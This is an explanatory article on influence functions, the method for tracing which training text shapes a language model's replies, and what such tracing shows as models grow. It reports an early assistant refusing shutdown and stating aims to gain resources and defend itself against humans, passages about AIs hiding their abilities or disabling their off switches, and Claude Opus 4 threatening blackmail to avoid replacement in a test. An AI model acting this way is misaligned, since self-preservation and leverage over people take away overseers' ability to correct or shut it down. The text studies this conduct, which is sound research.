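A model may not depend on its most influential training samples, even when influence really is concentrated in them. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied how training text affects induction heads, the attention components that help a model continue a repeated pattern, in open Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. The influence scores again followed a power law, and the top 10% of training samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. Removing high-scoring samples, at most 10% of the data, delayed the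 heads or temporarily weakened them, while removing the same number at random had little effect. But the heads eventually reached similar strength without the high-scoring samples. They also continued to develop when Chen and colleagues randomly excluded 95% of the samples during the period when the heads normally form.

High-scoring samples therefore sped up learning that the model could also have done from other text. But many samples can teach an induction head, because it helps predict almost any repetitive text. An obscure fact may appear in only a few documents, so the induction head result is weak evidence about how models learn such facts.

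### From small scores to many sources

None of the eight distributions on the 52 billion parameter model contained a score above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. In one published list, for a question about a bullet fired without gravity or air resistance, the top six scores were 0.061, 0.055, 0.051, 0.046, 0.045 and 0.045. No passage stands out from the rest. (Scores above 1 do occur elsewhere. For a school arithmetic problem on the 810 million parameter model, a sequence repeating the tokens "rlca" and "add" scored 1.089.)

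Grosse and colleagues compare these scores with the information in a completion, measured in nats. A completion with probability $p$ under the model contains $-\ln p$ nats, so one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 contains about 6.9. They argue that the completions contain much more than 1 nat, so the model must have learned them from many examples together. The shutdown reply is 58 words long, so even at an assumed 1 nat per word, a passage scoring 0.1 would account for only 1/580 of its information.

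This argument is weaker for short completions. If a model gives the completion "hydrogen and oxygen" a probability of 90%, the completion has only about 0.1 nats of information left. The model may have learned a great deal from its training text to reach that 90%, but the 0.1 nats don't measure how much.

Group effects are a more general difficulty, because influence can be spread over many sequences that contain the same text. If a passage appeared hundreds of times in the training data, each copy would get a low score. Low scores are therefore evidence against dependence on a single document, but they don't rule out memorisation.

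Ruis and colleagues divided each influence score by the completion's information in nats so that scores could be compared between completions. On this measure, individual documents usually had less influence on mathematical reasoning than on factual answers, especially in the larger model. Influence at a given rank also varied more between factual questions than between reasoning questions. This suggests that the models drew on a more general set of documents for reasoning, while influence on factual answers depended more on whether particular documents were in the sample.

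The shape of the tails complicates this reading. For questions the 35 billion parameter model answered correctly, the average slope was −0.36 for reasoning and −0.32 for facts. The steeper slope for reasoning means that its top documents had a larger share of the total influence, although they had less influence in absolute terms. Ruis and colleagues thought one might expect the reverse. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over more documents, but they say noise could also be the cause.

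### The famous-passage test

Grosse and colleagues found no clear case of memorisation in the many ordinary assistant replies they examined. They looked for copied sentences and for paragraphs that followed a source's sequence of ideas. They considered the passages selected by word overlap the most relevant for this search, because even a reworded copy would probably share many words with its source.

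The researchers had found no copying, so they checked that influence functions could detect it. They ran six queries that the assistant could complete from memory: the Gettysburg Address, the opening of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech, Hamlet's soliloquy, a verse by Omar Khayyam, and a proverb about birds of sorrow. They searched unfiltered text, and for every query the most influential sequences contained the passage itself. Near-identical copies filled the top 100 places, and the result held for all the models they tested.

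The top scores also differ widely in size. On the 52 billion parameter model, the top sequence for the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, so one more copy of that sequence would make the completion about 57% more probable. The top sequence for the Tolstoy line scored only 0.009, which corresponds to an increase of less than 1%. Length explains part of the gap, since the completions are 47 and 9 words long, but the Gettysburg score is still about ten times higher per word. Perhaps the model had already learned the Tolstoy line so well that another copy could hardly improve its prediction.

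The Tolstoy score is far below the 0.126 for the cleaning-robot passage's influence on the assistant's refusal of a bargain, although that passage was related to the refusal only by theme. The size of the top score therefore cannot be used to distinguish a memorised line from a newly composed reply. The content of the top passages is better evidence against copying, because they repeat the query's text for famous quotations, but Grosse and colleagues found no such repetition for ordinary replies.

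The test shows that the method can find exact copies of text that appears many times in the data. These were easy cases because the scanned sequences included at least 100 near-identical copies. The test did not include a passage that occurs only once or twice in the corpus, or one that the model had learned and could restate in different words. Grosse and colleagues accept that the models may have memorised text in subtler ways that the study could not detect.

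### What a partial search can miss

To decide how long their scans should be, Grosse and colleagues used the fitted power laws to estimate how many unfiltered sequences they would need to search to find ten as influential as the word-overlap filter's top ten. For most queries the estimate was about 5 million sequences, and most of their scans were at least twice as long. This rule ensures that the scan finds some highly influential passages, but not necessarily the most influential one.

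A random scan of 2% of the training text has a 98% chance of missing a document that occurs only once. If the corpus contains 100 scattered copies, the chance of finding at least one is about 87%. Such a scan is therefore much better at detecting memorisation of common text than at detecting reliance on a rare source.

Because of the heavy tail, the highest score in a sample may also be far below the highest in the corpus. Under a power law, the typical top score grows in proportion to $n^{1/(\alpha-1)}$, where $n$ is the number of sequences searched. For the shutdown exchange, searching 50 times as much text would raise the top score about 21-fold, so a top score of 0.1 in the sample would correspond to about 2 in the full corpus. With an exponent of 3.8, closer to those of Ruis and colleagues, the increase would be about fourfold. Both figures extend the fitted curve far beyond the data,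 so they are not reliable predictions, but they show that a sample without scores above 1 is weak evidence that the corpus has none.

Ruis and colleagues considered whether influence looked diffuse in their results only because their sample of 2.5 billion tokens missed rare documents that the models depended on for reasoning. They thought this unlikely, partly because the top documents were clearly relevant to the problems, and partly because it seemed implausible that a model would need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers.

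They also checked whether documents in the sample that contained the answers ranked highly. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual reasoning steps in documents outside the top 500, so these answers were in the sample but had little estimated influence. The check was less informative for the questions on slopes and linear equations, where they found answers to only three steps outside the top 500.

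A more complete search of the training data could give better evidence of whether a model recalled a particular answer. Grosse gave the example of a model that solves a programming problem. If researchers could search the entire training set and found no similar example, the model would probably be doing something more creative than recalling a solution.

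## What the top-ranked passages show as models grow

In the lists that Grosse and colleagues published, the passages with the highest influence scores for the 810 million parameter model often have only a few words in common with the query. Those for the 52 billion parameter model tend to share the query's subject, situation or method. Grosse and colleagues concluded that larger models generalise at a more abstract level, which Anthropic called perhaps the most striking trend in the study.

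### The main examples

In one example, the assistant refuses a bargain between its "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" modules, warning that such trades encourage "a race to the bottom". The small model's top passage, which scores 0.681, contains the same phrase in an argument about parody and misinformation. The large model's top passage, which scores 0.126, is the article about a cleaning robot. It discusses how to design an objective that keeps a machine from doing damage. This is the same general problem of building safety into an AI system's goals, though the article mentions no bargain.

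In the parody query, a user claims to have a condition that makes the brain read true statements as false, asks for false answers, and then asks who the prime minister of Canada is. The assistant names Justin Bieber and invents a record in office that includes making the rock band Nickelback the official government band. The small model's top 50 passages all contain keywords from the reply, such as "Nickelback" or "ball-in-a-cup". One of them, a blog post about Nickelback's Grammy nomination, scores 2.570. Taken literally, that score means one more copy of the post would make the reply 13 times as probable. The large model's top 50 contain political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures. One of them, with a score of 0.096, imagines the districts of a Scottish island negotiating separate trade deals after Brexit. This example is better evidence than the others because it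 describes 50 passages for each model instead of one or two.

The mathematics query is a school problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. For the small model, Grosse and colleagues show a legal text about whether the clips that held up an elevator car were safety devices (0.411). The large model's top passage is a worked trigonometry problem (0.083). The second passage uses sums to explain why people's friends have more friends on average than they do (0.081).

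The programming query is the start of a binary search with variables named A, B, C and D. Binary search finds a number in a sorted list by checking the middle item and discarding half the list each time. The small model's example is a text that repeats those letters (0.149). The large model's example is a Java program for essentially the same algorithm, with ordinary variable names (0.015). The Java program and the query have little in common except the procedure. Both compute a midpoint and then move one end of the search range just past it.

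The role-play queries, including the shutdown exchange, show a similar contrast between smaller and larger models. English passages also have more influence on translated queries as models grow.

The large model's passages do share some words with the queries. Natalia sells her clips to "friends", a word the passage about friendship repeats constantly. The cleaning-robot article contains "harm", "explicit" and "reward", which also appear in the assistant's refusal. Unlike "clips" in the elevator case, these words are part of the subject. Even so, they make it hard to tell by reading alone how much of a score comes from theme and how much from vocabulary.

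### Simple facts are an exception

For simple factual queries, Grosse and colleagues report that the top 100 passages often contain the fact in question at every model size. For the query about inflation, the passage shown for the small model (score 0.122) comes from an economics text that names the consumer price index as the most common measure. The passage shown for the large model (score 0.055) is a set of quiz questions that makes the same point.

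Factual queries are an exception because a passage that states a fact usually repeats the words of a query about it, so the right passages would rank highly even for a model that responds only to shared words. This makes it hard to tell literal from abstract generalisation using factual queries. The parody and programming queries are better tests because a passage can closely resemble them in kind while sharing few distinctive words.

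### The crowdworker study

Single examples cannot show what a typical top passage looks like. Grosse and colleagues also hired crowdworkers through Surge AI to read the six highest-scoring passages for each of seven queries at each of three model sizes, 126 query–passage pairs in all. The workers summarised each passage and described how it related to the query. Grosse and colleagues report that the workers found a majority of the passages relevant.

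The workers' published descriptions allow a rough comparison between model sizes. For each query, the table shows how many of the six passages meet one simple criterion, based on those descriptions.

| Query | What counts as a match | 810 million | 6.4 billion | 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet fired without gravity or air resistance | Physics or bullets | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Frodo's journey to Mount Doom | *The Lord of the Rings* | 6 | 4 | 6 |
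| Measure of inflation | Names the consumer price index | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| First US president | Mentions George Washington | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A babysitter's pay | A calculation or maths problem | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Binary search | Program code | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Bargain between modules | Discusses AI | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | | 19 of 42 | 15 of 42 | 32 of 42 |

Several of these cases are hard to judge, but the large model's lead is too big to depend on them. The 6.4 billion parameter model matches less often than the smallest one, so the table does not show steady improvement with size. The small model also does as well as the largest, or slightly better, on the bullet and Mount Doom queries. Its top passage for the bullet query is a conversation with Stephen Hawking that contains the same question in the same words, so it is both a literal match and highly relevant.

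The president query is an exception to the trend. The large model's top passage is about the television series *Doctor Who*, and its score is only 0.014. Perhaps the model already predicts "George Washington" so well that no passage can help much, which would let irrelevant ones rank highest.

For the babysitter query, the small model's top passage is about German politics and scores 9.924, and the next five consist mostly of source code. Taken literally, that score means one more copy of the political text would make the answer about 20,000 times as probable. This is so implausible that the list probably reflects errors in the estimates more than how the small model learned arithmetic.

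The instructions also encouraged workers to find connections by telling them that the passages may have influenced a chatbot and that some connections might be subtle, although workers could call a passage irrelevant. One worker suggested that dollar signs in code might be linked to the babysitter's wages. Another connected an article on photography to the bullet query through the word "shots". Grosse and colleagues did not give the workers randomly chosen passages for comparison, so the study cannot show how often people would find a connection where none exists.

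### Selection and filtering

Hand-picked examples can make the top passages for a small and a large model look different even when the two lists are similar. Suppose a third of the passages in each list share the query's theme. A researcher who picks a keyword match from one list and a thematic match from the other will appear to have found a difference.

Grosse and colleagues usually showed the first passage on the filtered list, but the Java binary search program they showed was third. Above it were a Python program with if–else statements and a Java program for quicksort, a sorting algorithm, neither of which performs the same task as the query. The small model's top 100 also contained real code, so the top of the large model's list gives a weaker contrast than the published example. The choice of passage mattered less for the mathematics query, because the large model's top passage was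 also a worked problem and the five passages skipped for the small model only repeated tokens such as "add".

The sparsity filter could also affect the comparison. It removes passages whose influence comes almost entirely from a few tokens, as would be expected if a single shared word or short phrase were responsible. The remaining passages may therefore look more thematic than the full list. For example, on the inflation query, the small model's published passage scores 0.122, but all six passages the crowdworkers read for that model score between 0.151 and 0.190. If Grosse and colleagues followed their usual rule, all six had failed the filter. Only one of the six named the consumer price index, so the small model's success on this query looks less clear without filtering.

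The filter applied to every model, so it would exaggerate the trend only if it removed more literal matches from the large model's lists. Hand selection cannot easily explain the difference in the crowdworkers' lists either, because those include all of the top six passages.

### The effect of gradient size

An influence score depends on the size of a passage's gradient as well as its direction. For two gradients $a$ and $b$, ignoring the curvature correction, the score is proportional to

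$$a^\top b=\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert\cos\phi$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between them. A passage with a gradient of length 10 and a cosine of 0.05 would beat one with a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.4, even though the second is much better aligned with the query. Text that a model predicts badly tends to have a large gradient, so it can rank highly for many unrelated queries.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured how scaling every gradient to the same length affects the rankings for a model with 8 billion parameters. They searched all 365 million passages of its training data for those that most influenced its answers to 5,415 factual prompts. To check the results, they trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the correct answer's probability.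 Passages ranked with unscaled gradients raised that probability by an average of 0.04%, compared with 1.95% for passages ranked with scaled gradients. Without scaling, long and irrelevant passages often ranked near the top.

Grosse and colleagues did not normalise their scores. All their sequences had 512 tokens, which rules out differences in length, but repetitive or badly predicted text could still have unusually large gradients. If this problem is worse in smaller models, the 810-million-parameter model might have sensible thematic matches ranked below these outliers. The source code in its babysitter list is consistent with this explanation. However, Chang and colleagues' comparison used a simpler curvature correction than EK-FAC, so normalisation might make less difference to Grosse and colleagues' 2023 results.

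Normalisation also changes what the score measures. The unnormalised score estimates the effect of adding a whole passage, so a passage with a large gradient may deserve a high rank. But the normalised rankings better predicted the effect of real training steps, which suggests that many of the outliers were noise.

### Wording that a large model already knows

Saturation, in which wording that a model already predicts well receives a low score, could also produce this contrast. Suppose the small model gives "bottom" a probability of 0.3 after "race to the", and the large model gives it 0.95. If a token has probability $p$, its log-probability rises at a rate of $1-p$ as the model's raw output for that token increases. This factor appears in the gradients of both the query and the passage, so their product contains $0.7^2=0.49$ for the small model and $0.05^2=0.0025$ for the large one. Before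 any curvature correction, the shared phrase would contribute about 200 times less in the large model.

Thematic passages could then rise to the top only because passages with shared phrases no longer outrank them. The scores do fall as models grow in every comparison above, by a factor of about 2 for inflation and 27 for the parody.

Saturation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A large model has learned famous quotations well, yet copies of them still filled the top 100 places at every size. Saturation also doesn't explain why the remaining passages share a theme with the query rather than being random. It does suggest the more limited conclusion that what the large model could still learn about a reply is more abstract, but the scores don't show how it first learned the wording.

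### The coarser approximation

Grosse and colleagues used the coarser, split version of EK-FAC only for the 52 billion parameter model. That model is also the only one in the crowdworker study whose passages match the queries much more often than the smallest model's do, so the higher match rate coincides with a change in method.

The curvature correction probably shrinks directions that correspond to general features of topic and style. A less accurate correction might shrink them too little, which would raise the ranking of passages that share only a topic with the query.

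This probably did not cause the trend. The split made little difference to the scores for the 810 million parameter model, and without curvature correction, its top passages were mostly unrelated to the query. A poorer approximation seems more likely to add noise than to rank satire highly for a parody query. Applying the split to the smallest model and comparing its top passages before and after would be a more direct test than the reported correlation.

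### Facts and scale in later work

Chang and colleagues measured a related trend. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same data in the same order, and checked whether the most influential text stated the fact that the model had to complete. For this comparison they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. They used the mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the position of the first sentence that states the fact. If those positions are 1, 2 and 10 for three facts, the result is $(1+0.5+0.1)/3\approx0.53$.

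The measure rose with model size, reaching 0.365 for the largest model, and also rose as each model trained on more text. Chang and colleagues conclude that more capable models rely more on text that states the relevant fact. The real trend may be stronger, because their method compressed the gradients of all three models to the same number of dimensions, which seemed to reduce the method's accuracy most for the largest model.

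Here, influence moved towards literal statements as models grew. The crowdworkers' inflation lists show the same shift: one of the small model's six passages named the consumer price index, compared with all six of the large model's. This shift looks like the reverse of the 2023 finding, but both fit the idea that influential text becomes more relevant with scale. For a fact, the most relevant text is usually a direct statement, while for a parody it may be another parody with different people in it.

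Influential passages and passages that state the fact still did not fully overlap. BM25, which does not use the model, found fact-stating sentences more reliably than influence did, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.592. But training on BM25's top ten sentences raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.41%, compared with 0.90% for the top ten by influence. Training on sentences known to state the fact raised it by 0.52%.

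Some influential passages did not state the fact but resembled the prompt in form. For the prompt "Disneyland is named after", the top passage stated that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. This is a structural match because it relates two names in the same way, and a literal match because it repeats the words "is named after". Other passages matched only part of a name. For a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor with a blog on Ethiopia. Chang and colleagues suggest that when the model lacks information about a person, its answer may be based on associations between names and countries.

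The share of passages that stated the fact or named its people and places fell for the most common facts, those that appeared at least 10,000 times in the training data. Chang and colleagues suggest saturation as one possible reason. Saturation would also fit the large model's poor list of passages for the first US president.

The arithmetic results show why relevant passages are weak evidence of ability. The 8 billion parameter model solved only 1.6% of arithmetic word problems, yet the top passages for the correct answers generally contained mathematical operations and similar word problems. A model can therefore draw on relevant text without having learned to do the task, so the worked sums in the 52 billion parameter model's list do not show that it had learned a general method for solving such problems.

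Ruis and colleagues found that individual documents matter less for reasoning than for facts, especially in the larger of their two models. This is compatible with a shift towards broader influence, but it concerns how widely influence is spread, which is separate from how abstract it is. Their results also support the finding that influencing an answer is different from containing facts that support it. According to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary, documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

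### Does data affect small and large models differently?

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found that the same change in training data usually affects small and large language models similarly. This is surprising if small models learn from shared words and large ones from shared themes. They trained models of several sizes on ten datasets and measured their losses on six sets of test text. The datasets that gave low losses for models with 57 million parameters generally did so for models with 760 million, although the small models used 175 times less computation. This was true even on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing.

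Models with 40 million parameters tracked the largest ones less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests. When individual test items were compared, the losses of small and large models moved together for most items in HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, but less reliably for those in SQuAD.

These results are compatible with the 2023 finding because the two studies measured different things. Khaddaj and colleagues changed the whole training set and compared losses, while Grosse and colleagues ranked individual passages by their effect on one completion. Suppose one dataset contains more mathematics than another. Training on it might help a small model mostly through more frequent number words, and a large model mostly through worked solutions. Both models would have a lower loss on mathematical text than if they had been trained on the other dataset, even if their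 lists of influential passages did not overlap.

The studies' model sizes do not overlap either. The largest language model in the 2025 study has 760 million parameters, slightly fewer than the smallest in the 2023 study, so the 2025 study could not detect a change that appears only at tens of billions of parameters.

Khaddaj and colleagues compared individual training examples, but only for image classifiers. Scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller predicted the largest network's behaviour almost as well as its own scores did. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the scores and the results of retraining fell only from 0.21 to 0.19. The most helpful and most harmful images also overlapped considerably across network sizes. These results make a large change in influential text more surprising, but image classification may have no equivalent of the difference between sharing a phrase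 and sharing a theme.

The crowdworkers' lists for the two smaller language models in the 2023 study share at least two passages, an article on interest rates in India and an essay that mentions Frodo's quest. Neither appears in the corresponding list for the largest model. Six passages per list are too few to show much about the rankings as a whole. Comparing how all four models rank the same few million passages would show much more directly whether influence changes gradually or abruptly.

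### Measuring abstraction

Grosse and colleagues judged abstraction by reading the passages rather than measuring it, and the crowdworkers described connections without rating them. To test the trend, one could count the distinctive words that each top passage shares with its query, then ask readers who don't know the model size to rate how similar the themes are. Randomly chosen passages would provide a baseline. If the trend is real, the theme ratings should rise with model size even among passages with equal word overlap.

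Without such a measure, readers can draw different conclusions from the same study. Sindlinger and colleagues summarise the 2023 results as showing that surface features, rather than meaning, drive influence. This fairly describes many of the 810 million parameter model's lists, but Grosse and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite about the largest model.

Kowal and colleagues (2026), as described by Sindlinger and colleagues, found that standard influence scores rank examples tied to generic concepts in a query above those with the specific trait of interest. They found the trait more directly by measuring influence on a chosen concept instead of on the probability of the text. A thematic match may therefore partly reflect how the standard scores rank examples. That would not by itself explain a difference between model sizes, but it makes a thematic match weaker evidence that the model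 has learned the particular idea in its reply.

Sindlinger and colleagues looked for specific grammatical patterns and facts in influential sentences and found that the sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. Their models had at most a few hundred million parameters, so this kind of indirect relevance does not require tens of billions. It may still become more common or extend to more complex themes as models grow.

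## What the top-ranked passages show about role-play and talk of shutdown

Grosse and colleagues report that an early version of Anthropic's assistant sometimes spoke as if it were a machine with dangerous aims. It did this in many situations, though it often added that the scenario was unrealistic or unethical. The researchers used three of these replies as queries to find out whether the model was imitating its training data or planning how to reach a goal.

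### The three queries

In the shutdown exchange, the assistant refuses to be switched off because it enjoys living and learning.

In the paperclips query, the user asks for a plan to make many paperclips and suggests thinking like "a superintelligent goal-directed agent". The assistant's seven-step plan includes building a massive automated factory, defending it against attempts to shut down production, and continuing until resources run out. The plan resembles the "paperclip maximizer", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a powerful AI that endangers humanity because its only aim is to make paperclips.

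In the superintelligent query, the user only asks what the assistant's goals are. The assistant replies that it wants to become superintelligent, acquire as many resources as possible and defend itself against threats from humans.

For the 810 million parameter model, the top passages have little in common with these replies beyond shared words. The passage shown for the paperclips query is just the word "paper" repeated, and its score of 0.910 means that one more copy of the passage in the training data would make the plan about 2.5 times as probable. For the superintelligent query, Grosse and colleagues show a jumble of text about servers for the video game *Minecraft* (0.229). It tells players to gather resources, survive and defend themselves against "other hostile players", while the assistant's reply mentions "other hostile agents". The shutdown list includes a history of Anglican churches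 in the American colonies, a report on an Israeli coalition with "no right to continue existing", and an article about arsenic in the groundwater of Bangladesh.

For the 52 billion parameter model, the top passages for the paperclips and superintelligent queries are almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Many of those for the paperclips query discuss Bostrom's thought experiment. The paperclips passage that Grosse and colleagues print ranked fourth, with a score of 0.075. It speculates that an AI with a motive to preserve itself might hide its abilities until humans could no longer interfere. The passage shown for the superintelligent query (score 0.088) argues that a robot sent to fetch coffee would disable its off switch, because it could not fetch the coffee if it were switched off.

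The large model's top passage for the shutdown exchange is a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a spaceship's crew is about to leave behind Hal, the ship's computer, and Hal asks them to explain why they cannot stay. In the next passage, a man nearly dead of thirst in a desert watches a snake and drinks windscreen-wiper fluid. Grosse and colleagues also searched passages selected for word overlap, and the top one there is an imagined argument between the body parts of a person with several chronic illnesses. They see in all three passages a desire to go on living or operating when the end may be near.

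### The full shutdown list

The top ten passages for the shutdown exchange are more mixed than these examples. Four feature a machine that talks with people: Hal, a file of stock chatbot answers about emotions, a home assistant that refuses to unlock its owner's front door, and an online thread in which someone writes as a network of alien machines. Two more are about human survival: the desert scene and a story in which aliens consider whether to let humanity live. The other four are a dialogue between geometric shapes, a commentary on an American intelligence report about jihadists, an account of a truck sale that went wrong, and an argument that the state cannot force anyone to donate bone marrow.

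By this rough count, six of the ten passages fit the theme. That still contrasts clearly with the small model's list, where every passage contains a phrase such as "continue existing" or "as long as" but hardly any has a related subject.

The large model's list still contains some shared wording. The bone marrow passage contains "do not consent", which also appears in the assistant's refusal. The intelligence report mentions "dependence on the continuation of" certain conflicts, and the assistant says that its existence "depends on the continuation of this experiment". Even the alien story, which fits the theme well, contains "continue existing". The full list therefore seems to include matches in both theme and wording.

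Some of the thematic matches also depend on how one reads them. In the Hal passage, a crew member keeps a hand near the cutoff switch, but Hal is only sorry that the crew is leaving and does not refuse to be switched off. In the argument between body parts, one voice hopes to stop breathing. A reader who has just seen the shutdown exchange may notice a will to live in both passages, while another might say they are about loneliness and pain.

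### The argument for imitation

Grosse and colleagues describe a range of mechanisms that could produce such replies. At one extreme, the model stitches together pieces of training text without regard to their meaning. At the other, it simulates a character in great psychological detail or runs a planning algorithm to work out how to achieve the character's aims. They considered the second extreme rather implausible for the models of the time. A model could also fall in between, for example by learning how certain kinds of character behave in certain situations without understanding why.

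*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* found no sentences in the training text that nearly matched the role-play replies, as with the assistant's more ordinary replies. This is evidence against the model simply stitching together sentences it has seen. The paper concludes that the model imitates at a more abstract level, and its most striking example is a scene of a person struggling to survive in the desert. If the influence score is right, reading that scene made the model more likely to write a machine's refusal to be shut down.

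If the assistant had resisted shutdown because it had worked out that staying on would help it achieve some further goal, Grosse and colleagues would expect the influential passages to include some about complex plans. They found none. Imitation explains the passages they did find, so by Occam's razor they see no need to assume anything more sophisticated.

The researchers call this weak evidence and say they cannot rule out planning. If a model learned to plan from many examples, each one might have too little influence to reach the top of the list. They also studied only pretrained models, so the scans could not detect a goal that the assistant acquired during fine-tuning.

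### Would a model with goals produce a different list?

The lists support imitation only to the extent that a model with lasting goals would have produced different ones. Suppose a list like the one for the shutdown exchange had a 90% chance of appearing if the model was imitating, and a 75% chance if it had formed a lasting goal of survival. Seeing the list would multiply the odds in favour of imitation by

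$$\frac{0.90}{0.75}=1.2$$

and even odds would become 6 to 5. The percentages are invented, but the real ones may well be about as close.

For example, a model might have an internal signal that means "this speaker wants to survive". Strengthening that signal would make the assistant's refusal to be shut down more probable, and it would also help the model predict a story about a man fighting for his life. The gradients of the two texts would then overlap, and the story would get a high influence score. An imitating model would turn the signal on only when the text involved such a character, while a model with a lasting goal would keep it on all the time. The signal is on during the shutdown exchange in either case, so the scores could be the same. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to see how the model behaves across many situations, including ones that do not resemble stories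 about AI.

The lack of top-ranked passages about complex plans is weak evidence that the model doesn't plan. Planning may not depend much on any one document, and Ruis and colleagues found this to be true of mathematical reasoning. A model might also learn to plan by building a complex new circuit during training, and influence functions are likely to miss the events in which that happens.

Even a model that could plan well would need little planning to write these replies. The shutdown reply only states a preference, and the paperclip plan lists generic steps towards an end that many articles describe. A better test would use a query that required the model to combine unfamiliar facts to reach a goal.

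The article about the coffee robot explains why almost any goal would give a machine a reason to protect itself. A model could learn from it that AIs in such articles resist being switched off, which would be imitation, or it could learn the argument and apply it to new cases, which would be closer to strategic reasoning. The article could have a high score in either case, so the score alone doesn't show which one the model learned.

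A model can also imitate and plan at the same time. To write convincingly as a character who schemes, it has to work out a scheme that suits the situation, even if it learned to scheme from stories.

### Changing the amount of text about AI

Influence scores only estimate how adding more of a certain kind of text would change a model. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, measured this directly by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying how much text about AI was in the training data.

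Tice and colleagues trained one version of the model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed general discussion of AI and text about hostile nonhuman minds, such as Hal and other evil AI systems. This filter flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data. They trained the other two versions on the unfiltered text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the training data. In one set of documents, AIs in high-stakes situations choose a harmful action, such as deceiving their developers, while in the other set they choose a safe action, often after considering the harmful one. The documents imitate many kinds of writing, including news articles, research papers and science fiction.

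Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. About two thirds of the questions came from articles and similar sources, and the artificial documents described situations like the ones in these questions. The rest came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

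| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. This supports the view that such text affects how a model behaves when it speaks as an AI. The filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI, so the result does not show that frightening stories were responsible.

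Adding documents about misaligned AI had a much smaller effect, and none on the textbook questions. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the 45% and 51% on the article questions are both close to chance. There may still be strong preferences on particular questions that cancel out in the average.

The clearest result came from adding documents about aligned AI. The model chose the misaligned action in only 6% of the textbook questions, which rules out simple memorisation of answers from the documents. A model that imitated the safe AIs in the documents would behave this way, and so would a model that had come to value safe behaviour. The experiment therefore cannot separate imitation from lasting goals any better than the influence scores can.

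Much of the effect survived fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on the same conversations and preference data, then tested them with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model that had read about aligned AI chose misaligned actions 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model that had read extra documents about misaligned AI also did better than the unfiltered model after fine-tuning, although simple imitation would predict the opposite. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. When they added such documents late in pretraining, some of the resulting increases in misaligned choices lasted through fine-tuning.

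Timing mattered for the helpful documents too. A model trained on about 500 million tokens of them in the final 1% of pretraining made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after fine-tuning, close to the 13.2% for a model trained on roughly ten times as many tokens spread throughout training. Influence scores cannot show these timing effects because they use only the model's state at the end of training.

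These models are small, and the two-choice questions test a model's stated choices rather than its actions. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so Tice and colleagues could not repeat the runs to measure how much the results vary by chance. They have released the models and data, so other researchers could check whether an influence scan finds the documents known to have changed the models' behaviour.

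### Blackmail by Claude Opus 4

Anthropic has given a similar explanation for the behaviour of one of its commercial models, Claude Opus 4. In a test described by Fortune (2025), testers gave the model information indicating that another AI system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic said in its safety report that the model generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself, but sometimes took extremely harmful actions when it had no ethical option. The testers had designed the scenario to leave it only two real choices, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail.

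Anthropic later considered three explanations in a post on its Alignment Science blog. Its training for good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded such actions, or the model might have generalised badly from some other part of its training. Third, safety training might not have covered situations like this one, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Anthropic now thinks the third explanation is largely responsible.

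Anthropic has also suggested that Claude's blackmail threats came from what the model learned in pretraining. Ars Technica (2026), in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". In a post quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company adds that fine-tuning at the time made the behaviour neither worse nor better. Training on examples of good behaviour did not fix the problem by itself, and teaching the model why misaligned behaviour is wrong helped most.

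The explanation fits the 2023 lists, in which fiction and articles about dangerous AI made a similar kind of reply more likely. It also fits Tice and colleagues' finding that text about AI affects a model's choices. But it remains a hypothesis. In October 2026, Silicon Canals corrected an article that had presented science fiction as a proven cause rather than the researchers' preferred explanation. The publication also noted that later models may have read descriptions of the test during pretraining, which makes their better results harder to interpret.

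The Next Web (2026) took the explanation further, suggesting that a pattern learned from stories would be much less mysterious than a model with real goals. This confuses the source of a behaviour with the way a model produces it. The idea of blackmail may have come from fiction, but to blackmail the engineer, Claude still had to connect two facts from its messages, infer that one gave it power over the other, and write a threat that suited the situation. That requires at least a little planning, and the blackmail would be harmful in a real office whatever its origin.

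### Influence on a concept instead of a reply

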